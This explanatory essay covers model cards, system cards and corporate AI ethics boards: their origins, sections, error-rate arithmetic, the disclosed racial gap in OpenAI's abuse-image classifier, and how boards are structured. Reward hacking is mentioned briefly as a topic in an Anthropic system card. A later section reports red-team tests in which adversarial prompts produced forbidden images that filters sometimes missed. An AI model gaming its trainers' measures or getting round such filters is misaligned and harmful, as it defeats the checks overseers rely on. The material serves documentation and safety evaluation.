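# Corporate ethics boards and model cards as tools for documenting and mitigating AI risk

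## Model cards, ethics boards and how they are meant to work together

A model card is a document in which an AI model's maker explains what the model is for, how well it works, for whom it works badly and what risks remain. An ethics board is a body that a company sets up to promote its own ethical behaviour, and at an AI company its members may review a model before its public release. The two are meant to form one process. Staff test a model and write up the results. A board or committee reads the write-up and approves the release, or advises for or against it. The company then publishes a card for the people who will use the model.

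### Where model cards came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the card because anyone choosing a machine-learning model had almost nothing to go on. Organisations were already using such models in policing, medicine, education and hiring, yet no standard existed for describing how a model performed or where it failed. The nine authors compared this with electronics, where a component comes with a datasheet showing how it behaves under different test conditions. The documentation for a trained model, if the maker supplied any, contained very little about performance, intended use or likely pitfalls. (The paper dates from 2018 and its conference presentation from January 2019, so writers give either year.)

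Errors therefore came to light late, often through the people they affected. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women.

A single accuracy figure for the whole population can hide poor performance for a particular group. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for disaggregated evaluation, or reporting test results separately for each group of people or condition of use, and for combinations such as age and sex. They took the idea from older fields, including vehicle safety and medicine. Crash testers began using dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries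 in real collisions. Drug trials that included only men had led to women overdosing.

### Cards, system cards and internal records

The original model card was a record of one to two pages covering matters such as intended uses, test results and ethical considerations. Two similar kinds of document appeared at about the same time. A datasheet for datasets describes the data that developers use to train or test a model. A FactSheet is IBM's form of AI documentation, which people in several roles assemble and adapt for different readers. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) credits FactSheets and system cards with extending documentation to trustworthiness and the risks of deployment.

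A system card is a longer version of a model card that also covers the model's safeguards and the product around it. It is useful because few people use a model on its own. A typical product combines models with safety filters, third-party software and an interface, and Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that a component's behaviour may change once engineers integrate it into a larger system. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the idea, arguing that risk arises across the whole system of data, model and product.

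In practice people use the two names loosely. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats "model card" as the earlier term and notes that companies still use it for documents about whole systems, and use the other name for documents about models. The contents vary even more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five leading developers and found that the Mitchell proposal remained the conceptual baseline, but that scope, depth and structure differed greatly. Some documents covered topics for which the 2018 template has no heading. Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered reward hacking (a model gaming the measure its trainers use to score it) and the welfare of the model itself.

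One or two pages are no longer enough to document a model. Winecoff and Bogen note that the technical reports for GPT-4 and Llama 2 can run past 50 pages. Microsoft instead splits its documentation into separate cards. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company has published 20 cards for applications and platform services since January 2026, in addition to its model cards.

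Companies usually keep a fuller internal record than the document they publish. Internal reviewers see this record, which may include raw test results, legal advice or details that would help an attacker. Winecoff and Bogen insist on distinguishing the two, because a company can document a system thoroughly but publish little of it, and may leave the most relevant details out of the public card. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, staff record the results of risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, and the company publishes details of those assessments in system cards or other reporting at launch.

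### Four kinds of board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This deliberately broad definition leaves open who sits on the board, whether they work for the company, and whether anyone has to follow their recommendations. At least four kinds of body fit it, and they differ greatly in what they could do about a dangerous model.

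The phrase "ethics board" most readily brings to mind an outside advisory council, a group of experts whom a company invites from outside to comment on its plans. Axon, which makes Tasers for police forces, had an eleven-member board with two official meetings a year, and Google announced an eight-member council that was to meet four times a year. Both collapsed, Google's within about a week. Companies still set up such groups. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners to work with its own teams. A company can also bind itself by contract to follow an outside board's decisions, but Schuett and colleagues knew of only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts.

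An internal cross-disciplinary board draws its members from different parts of the company. IBM gave one its mandate in 2019 and describes it as responsible for governance and decision-making on responsible AI. Microsoft started its Aether committee, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", in 2016. Aether advised the leadership through expert working groups and helped to form the company's Office of Responsible AI in 2019, according to *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide* on Eric Horvitz's website. Above that office, Microsoft now has a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from across the business, which holds quarterly oversight meetings.

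Release committees have the narrower job of reviewing a particular model's test results and either approving its release or recommending for or against it. At Google DeepMind, a forum named Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI's process may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

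The last kind is a committee of the board of directors. Its members have legal authority over management, which members of the other bodies mostly lack. Directors set a company's priorities and can replace its senior executives. OpenAI (2025) stated that its directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders report to a directors' committee that also oversees environmental and social policy, which suggests more distant supervision. Some bodies belong to more than one category. Google's AGI Futures Council combines senior managers with directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and gives recommendations to both groups.

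Hardly any of the bodies with a say over releases have "ethics" in their names. IBM's did until the company renamed its AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board. IBM currently describes the board's mission as governance, standards and the practical application of principles, for AI and other technologies such as quantum computing. At Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the names refer to launches, responsibility, safety and security. The word "ethics" has survived more often in the names of advisory bodies, such as the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council that replaced Axon's first board. Someone looking for a company's "ethics board" may therefore find a group with no say over releases, or nothing at all, and miss the committee that decides.

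### How the review and the card connect

The original model card proposal links cards to ethics boards fairly loosely. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card should accompany a model once "careful review has determined that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks", but they did not specify who should do the review or how to weigh benefits against risks. They also suggested that the card's section on ethical considerations should, if possible, mention other steps the developers took, such as "review by an external board" or testing with a specific community.

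Google describes the same order in its own process. Before a launch, staff evaluate whether the safety guardrails address the risks or the model needs more protection, and experts review the launch against the company's standards. Google calls this stage "Launch Review and Reporting", and it includes the model card, which describes how the model works and what it is for.

Because the card is finished after the review, reviewers need either a draft of it or the internal record, so the quality of their decision depends on a document that outsiders may never see. And if only the models that pass review get a card, the public does not read about the ones that reviewers rejected, so published cards are poor evidence of how strict a company's review is.

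How much documentation the reviewers need also depends on their task. Schuett and colleagues describe three options at release: the board could assess the model's risks itself, run a sanity check on others' assessments, or commission an external review. A board that only runs a sanity check relies entirely on other people's documents. If the testers missed a danger or left it out, the board would probably miss it too.

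### Three ways a record could reduce risk

Documentation makes a model safer only if someone acts differently because of it. Having to write it could lead developers to run extra tests or think harder about possible harms. Reviewers could use it to stop, delay or change a release. People outside the company could read the published card and avoid using the model for something it does badly.

Winecoff and Bogen analysed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 21 empirical studies, and arrived at a similar list with four entries: encouraging ethical deliberation, improving development practices, helping people to collaborate on risks, and informing stakeholders about responsible use. Deliberation and better practices come mostly from writing the documentation, collaboration matters most when reviewing it, and stakeholders learn about responsible use by reading it.

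The argument for writing a model card is that developers find it awkward to leave a section blank. The template has them list the factors that might affect a model's performance and the factors they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Some users ran into the problem, and the team behind the classifier had reduced it by version five. The paper suggests that routine model cards might help teams catch such biases earlier. This is a reasonable conjecture, because the test that exposes the bias, which puts different identity terms into otherwise identical sentences, is not hard to run once somebody has thought of it.

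Winecoff and Bogen recommend writing the documentation during the work, because details of how people labelled data or handled a risk are very hard to reconstruct afterwards. A team that fills in the model card in the week before launch can still disclose a gap but will struggle to fix it.

Reviewers need the record before the decision is made, and it has to reach somebody who can act on it. Many directors work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues observe, rely on information from management. A written record at least preserves what management told them. Under OpenAI's framework, if the residual risk (the risk that remains once safeguards are in place) is above the acceptable level, the company is not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. Anyone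 with access to the justification could later check it against events.

Written documentation is also hard to avoid because reviewers have too many products to get to know each one first hand. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or roughly ten every working day, plus more than 450 reviews of uses it classes as sensitive.

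Outside readers are the most varied group. The main ones are deployers, organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or work. They could use cards to compare models and rule some out. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the entry on unsuitable uses from the warning labels on food and toys. They also hoped that policymakers would learn from cards how a system may fail, and that people harmed by a model could use the information to seek a remedy. All of these uses require readers to find the card, understand it and have some freedom to act on it. A 50-page technical report that serves an AI researcher well may be of little use to a clinic manager.

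Only these outside readers need a published card. A company could get the benefits of careful writing and internal review from a private record, but not from a public card put together after launch. All three effects depend on the record being accurate. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that introduced the cards, says that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and that standardisation is unlikely to be good enough soon to prevent misleading cards. It recommends using cards alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing and better channels for user feedback.

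Direct evidence that documentation improves governance is limited, as Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge. Only eight of the 37 proposals they examined came with empirical evidence about their use, and the original model card paper was not one of them. That paper included two completed cards as examples, one for the toxicity classifier and one for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Winecoff and Bogen class this as a feasibility analysis, which shows that people can complete the form.

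## What a model card records and how to read its numbers

The original template has nine sections and fits on a page or two. Mitchell and colleagues gave each section a few prompts and expected developers to adapt them to their model. Only one section holds test results, and the others mostly help readers judge those results. An accuracy of 95% means little unless the reader knows which people, cameras or comments the developers used in the test.

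### The nine sections

A card opens with a model details section, which lists who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and an address for questions. The developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest. The version number lets them check which release a known bug or a reported result applies to. Mitchell and colleagues did not want this section to force companies to reveal trade secrets, so a company may keep its training methods private.

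The intended use section lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind, followed by the uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope entry is meant to prevent mistakes that a sensible person might make, such as confusing the model with a similar technology or using it in a related setting. One example in the paper is a warning against using a text classifier on passages shorter than 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The developer can also recommend a better tool for an excluded use if one exists.

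An out-of-scope entry must be specific to be useful. "Not for high-risk applications" would leave readers to decide what counts as high risk. In their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues ruled out emotion detection, explaining that the people who labelled the photographs judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt. A recruiter who hoped to score candidates' enthusiasm could tell from this that the tool would not measure it.

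The factors section covers whatever might make the model work better or worse. The best-known factors are groups of people, and the relevant groups depend on where people will use the model and who is vulnerable there. The template also covers instruments and environments. A face detector's accuracy may depend on the camera's lens or background blurring, and such systems often do worse in low light or humid air.

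Results for groups of people depend on who assigned the group labels. A result for "women" may describe people whom a stranger judged to be women from a photograph. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves or, if those aren't available, labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions.

In the metrics section, the developer explains which performance measures it chose and why, where it set any cut-off, and how it estimated uncertainty. This guards against choosing measures that flatter the model. In the evaluation data section, the developer names the test sets, explains why it chose them and describes any filtering. Filtering matters because dropping difficult images improves the results. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test sets that outsiders could obtain and that included hard cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace with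 similar staff, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another that includes people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and the elderly.

The training data section would ideally be just as detailed, since a model can learn biases from that data. The paper says this is often impossible because the data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, it asks for at least basic information about how the data were distributed across groups.

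Under quantitative analyses, the developer reports results for single factors (unitary results, in the paper's terms) and for combinations of factors (intersectional results). A failed 1976 lawsuit shows why the combinations matter. Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The company hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for factory work. Because it hired both women and Black people, the judges concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. A model could likewise have acceptable results for women and for Black people while failing Black women.

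The eighth section, on ethical considerations, covers sensitive data, effects on health or safety, steps taken to reduce risk, and especially fraught uses. Developers should also try to state who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, or record that they considered these questions and could not answer them. This section is the closest to an ethics board's concerns and the hardest to hold developers to. Even the two sample cards give little detail here, and neither identifies anyone who might be harmed. The smile detector's entry notes only that the faces belong to celebrities and that the work inferred no new information about them. The toxicity classifier's entry lists five values, including community and inclusivity, and one concrete decision, to ignore a user's history for privacy.

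The last section, caveats and recommendations, is where developers record what they know they have not done. They may list groups missing from the test data, further tests needed in light of the results, or the features of a better test set. A reviewer short of time could reasonably start here, because an admitted gap is easy to turn into a question for the developer.

### Four error rates

A yes-or-no classifier makes a false positive (FP) when it flags something it should have passed, and a false negative (FN) when it passes something it should have flagged. Correct flags are true positives (TP), and correct passes are true negatives (TN). These counts give four error rates, each with a different denominator.

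| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of the truly negative cases that the model flags |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of the truly positive cases that the model misses |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of the model's flags that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of the cases the model passes that it should have flagged |

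Many cards give the same information as recall and precision instead of error rates. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, or one minus the false discovery rate.

People on different sides of a system care about different errors. In Mitchell and colleagues' surveillance example, the operator wants few false negatives, because each is a person the system failed to detect, while the people under surveillance want few false positives. The paper recommends listing all four error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

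The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Suppose a smile detector wrongly flags 10% of unsmiling faces and misses 10% of smiling ones in every group. In 1,000 photographs of young women, 500 of whom are smiling, it produces 450 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 10%. In 1,000 photographs of older men, 200 of whom are smiling, it produces 180 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 31%. The false positive and false negative rates, the first two measures in the table, are the same for both groups, but the detector's flags are about three times as likely to be wrong for older men as for young women.

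This also affects claims about fairness. Researchers use "equality of opportunity" to mean that false negative rates are the same across groups, and "equality of odds" to mean that false positive rates match too. The invented detector meets both standards. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model is fair by one definition when it is unfair by another, which is a good reason for the card to state the definition.

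Most classifiers produce a score, and someone picks a decision threshold above which the score counts as a yes. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. A developer can improve either error rate by moving the threshold, so readers learn very little from one rate without the other. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital cards should ideally include a slider, so that readers could see the results at the threshold they intend to use.

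A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off by chance. If a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 positive cases, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88 to 92%. If it catches 18 of 20, its recall is still 90%, but the interval is about 70 to 97%. Disaggregated evaluation widens the intervals because each split leaves fewer cases in each group, and intersectional groups are the smallest. In a table of twenty groups, one or two may look unusual by chance. If a card breaks down its results without giving intervals or sample sizes, readers may mistake chance differences between groups for real ones.

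### What the two sample cards found

The card for the smile detector reports all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues chose that threshold because all four rates then fell between 4% and 14%. They calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the rates vary between samples.

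The breakdown by age and gender showed a problem that those overall rates had hidden. The false discovery rate for older men was much higher than for any other group, so many of the older men whom the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning that the model missed a larger share of their real smiles. The paper suggests that further training on images of older men might help. It adds that the model may suit an application that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection, where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence. Mistakenly including a photo of someone who isn't smiling would do little harm there.

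The same card shows a gap between relevant and tested factors. It lists eight things that might affect the model: gender, age, race, skin type, camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity. It reports tests of only gender and age, because the data came from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs without the other labels. The caveats section, but not the charts, notes that the card does not capture race or skin type, although researchers had already linked skin type to disproportionate errors.

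The toxicity classifier's model card reports a different measure, pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pinned AUC calculates this probability on comments that mention a particular group together with a background sample of comments about other groups. Because it does not depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing versions of a model, but a website cannot use it to work out how many harmless comments its own settings would block.

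The card compares version 1, which had low scores for words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with version 5, whose scores were much more even. The testers swapped those words into template sentences instead of using real comments, because some groups receive so much abuse that their names and the abuse tend to appear together. The templates cover only a small set of very specific comments, as the caveats section notes, so the results show a real improvement on similar sentences but are weaker evidence about sarcasm or slang. A card for version 1 would also have misled anyone using version 5, and the paper calls for a new card with each release.

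### OpenAI's card for detecting abuse images

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a much more consequential classifier, which detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Platforms already find known images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of previously verified material. New images have no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to estimate whether they show abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST provides free safety tools and connected one of them, Coop, to the classifier at launch, so it is not a disinterested judge of the card.

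OpenAI's model card shares much of its contents list with the original template, including sections on architecture, data and training, intended uses, demographic performance and known limitations. It also has sections on removing duplicate images, testing by early partners and how OpenAI selected the version to launch. Duplicates matter because a classifier may label a test image correctly only because the same image was in its training data.

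Although the template encourages public datasets, the test data could not be public. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, and Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this is why no standard test sets exist. AI developers generally may not train on such material either, though reporting hotlines that lawfully hold it can grant limited, secure access. OpenAI worked with one of these hotlines, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, and used controlled data from past cases. Outside researchers therefore cannot download the test set to repeat the evaluation. According to ROOST, OpenAI uses the card to call for shared, independent benchmarks, which no single company could provide.

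The most troubling result is in the demographic section. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged as showing other reported racial groups. These recall figures mean that, out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the signal would miss about 387 tagged as showing Black people and 97 to 155 in each of the other groups. An abuse image tagged as showing a Black person was thus between two and a half and four times as likely to be missed.

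An average would have hidden most of this. If one abuse image in ten had the Black tag and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, overall recall would be about 85%, which sounds like a decent result.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the group was tiny. If the test had included only 100 abuse images tagged as Black, the confidence interval around 61.3% would run from about 52 to 70%, still well below 84.5%. The labels are a more serious problem. OpenAI reported results by estimated age, race and sex, but Rodriguez and colleagues object that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. The figure shows a disparity but not its cause, which could be skin tone, image quality, the mix of past cases or something else.

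Rodriguez and colleagues warn that platforms using the classifier might overlook the abuse of Black children more often than that of other children, provided the test images resemble real ones. They think OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result and should investigate the causes and demonstrate an improvement. Margaret Mitchell, first author of the original model card paper, and Camille François, who works at ROOST, are two of the five authors, so the article comes from people who had campaigned for such cards. That is a reason to discount their praise for publication somewhat, but the recall figures are OpenAI's own and are unfavorable to it.

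The card discloses other weaknesses. ROOST notes that performance is lower for images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that a team that knows where a classifier is weak can send those images to human reviewers or add other safeguards. The team could also lower the threshold, which would catch more abuse in every group but give the reviewers more false alarms.

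Buyers cannot tell whether a rival classifier would do better, because the other developers publish no model cards. ROOST has tried to make this missing information visible by giving every outside tool in Coop a place for a model card, even where the fields are empty.

### Why test results do not carry over to use

OpenAI's card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A test set usually contains plenty of positive cases, because testers need them to measure recall, but positive cases may be extremely rare on an ordinary website.

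In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 show abuse. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, both of which look excellent on a model card.

| | Abuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are right, or about 8%. The same classifier, tested on 1,000 abuse images and 1,000 harmless ones, would produce 900 correct flags and one wrong one, for a precision of 99.9%. Nothing about the classifier has changed between the two settings. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads that show abuse:

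precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If 1,000 of the million uploads showed abuse instead of 100, precision would rise to about 47%. A deployer therefore needs an estimate of *p* for its own platform to work out how many reviewers to hire, and no model card can supply one. Organisations that want free access to OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, which seems sensible when more than half of the flags may be wrong.

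OpenAI also tried to measure the classifier in conditions closer to real use, by testing it on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the results. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. It also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 200, so precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check, but the classifier would find about as much abuse as before.

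Three early partners also reported results, but their percentages cannot be compared directly because each has a different denominator. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is the precision for the highest-scoring flags, and it is far higher than the 8% in the invented example, as one would expect with a high threshold or a platform where abuse is more common. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit measured recall, and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

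### Why general-purpose models need a different document

The nine sections suit a model that does one job. A smile detector has an intended use, a short list of conditions that might affect its accuracy, and a right answer for every photograph. A general-purpose language model may draft contracts and debug software for users whose age, sex and race the developer does not know. Its intended use is close to "anything permitted", and the list of relevant factors is open-ended. The four error rates do not apply to an essay, because nobody can count it as a true or false positive without first deciding what would make it wrong.

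The template is also poorly suited to harms that arise when a model works well. It mostly exposes harm caused by errors, as when a classifier misreads a face or a comment. A language model that gives a novice accurate instructions for making a toxin becomes more dangerous as its performance improves, and no breakdown of accuracy by group would reveal this. The template's prompts on risks and fraught uses let a developer mention the problem, but they include no test for it.

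System cards add two kinds of evidence, tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of the safeguards meant to contain them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is a short example that includes both. One set of filters checks the user's prompt before an image is generated, and another checks any input images and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the product with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, both in standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools first. An automated grader decided whether each image broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements.

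| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the safeguards | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, out of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two modes look the same in the bottom row, but for different reasons. In standard mode, the model produces many forbidden images and the filters stop nearly all of them. In thinking mode, the model more often turns a bad request into a harmless image, but the filters miss one in eight of the forbidden images it makes. Recall (96.1% in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode) measures how good the filters are, while the bottom row shows how often an attack works. As OpenAI stresses, neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see forbidden images, because every prompt in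 the test was an attack.

The table has no false positive rate, so a reader cannot tell how many legitimate requests the safeguards refuse. A filter that blocked every picture would score 100% on safe outcomes. A smaller problem is that OpenAI reran the same prompts to collect enough forbidden images in thinking mode, and 6,944 images from repeated prompts contain less information than 6,944 separate attacks would.

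To test for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology, and tested its filter for such content on 772 images. It says the filter's recall and precision are comparable to those of its text-based systems, but does not give the figures in the card.

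Cards for the most capable language models give far more space to this kind of evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's November 2026 card under headings that include biological threats, cyber capabilities, alignment risk, malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection (hiding instructions to an AI in material it reads). Almost none of these topics has a counterpart in the original nine sections.

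Anthropic's recent releases show why documenting the model alone is no longer enough. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Any test of the model without safeguards would give the same result for both products, although they pose different risks to the public.

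The central findings in these cards are often judgements about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Readers cannot recalculate a judgement like this, as they can a false negative rate from four counts, because it rests on many tests and on the opinion of the people who weighed them.

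Decision thresholds of the older kind still apply, because safeguards are themselves classifiers. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards with a wide safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It reported that they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but intervened more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

Readers of a system card also need to know whether the safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as an agent working with software tools, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The company ran this test without the extra protections it applies to customers' requests, so the result probably overstates what a malicious customer could get from the product. OpenAI's 99% figure for images describes the product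 with its filters on, and is weak evidence of what the image model would do if someone removed them.

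## How ethics boards are set up and what power they have

Some ethics boards may be able to stop a launch, while others can only write to the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Together, these choices determine whether members see a model's documentation, whether they can demand more tests, whether they can delay or veto a release, and whom they can tell if the company ignores them.

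### Responsibilities and legal structure

Members of an ethics board usually see only the documents relevant to their duties. The board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. To oversee releases, members need each model's test results before launch. A board that advises directors on strategy might discuss research priorities and military partnerships for years without reading any test results.

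Board members get closest to the evidence when they support risk assessments. They could compare the record with a list of known hazards, try to get around a safety filter themselves, or commission outsiders to attack the system. Schuett and colleagues warn that staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. That would be dangerous if the board had time only for a sanity check.

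A board that can interpret the company's principles can object to a model even when its documentation is complete and accurate. Members might decide, for example, that releasing an easily misused model would violate "be socially beneficial", which was one of Google's AI principles when Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper. The decision matters more if the principles are public, because outsiders can then hold the company to them.

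The second choice is whether the board is part of the company or a separate legal entity under contract to it. Employees on an internal board can easily find documents and know whom to ask about them, but management can disband the board, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unpopular. Members of an external board are more independent, and their contract can bind the company, but they see only public information and whatever the company sends them. The company can keep them better informed by letting them attend research meetings or by bringing engineers to the board's own meetings.

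Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. This arrangement only partly separates the board from Meta, because Meta appoints the trustees.

### Members, votes and money

A board's membership affects how well it can understand what it receives. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and most of the boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members. The time members can give is just as important. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, so someone who attended both of the year's official meetings received $15,000. That pays for advice on a few products, but it could not pay for members to read every risk document at a company the size of Microsoft.

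How members join and leave the board affects how freely they can criticise the company. If the company appoints every new member, it can gradually change the board's direction. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the board choose its later members and forbidding the company to remove anyone over the substance of a decision.

Voting rules can prevent a board from acting at all. Suppose a ten-member board needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, and seven attend. All seven must agree, so any one of them can block a decision. Deadlock stops a launch that needs the board's approval, but allows it if the company may launch unless the board objects. A board that meets only when the company calls a meeting also can't respond to an emergency on its own initiative.

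Ethics boards seldom have binding power, and that power is limited. An outside board's contract can make its decisions enforceable, but a company that breaks the contract faces, at worst, legal liability for the breach. The contract may also let the directors override the board. Making an internal committee's decisions legally binding is very difficult or impossible, although management can grant the committee a veto for as long as management chooses. Schuett and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors, a power that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has.

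Board members without a veto can still put pressure on a company by publishing their advice or resigning, and employees and shareholders may support them. This pressure depends on whom the members may talk to, so a confidentiality agreement could remove most of an advisory board's influence even if its charter stays the same.

The last choice, resources, largely determines whether a board can get more tests done. A board with its own budget can hire an auditor without asking management to pay. Budgets range from almost nothing to $20 million a year for Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded several years in advance so that Meta can't easily use the money as leverage. Schuett and colleagues doubt that paying for audits would add much, since a company willing to accept an audit could commission one itself. This seems right for willing companies, but a board's own budget matters most when management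 would prefer not to know what an audit would find.

Information is harder for an ethics board to get than money. A company can withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to provide the most objective information.

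### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to consider issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed the members, who included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the drone company chief executive Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to start meeting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

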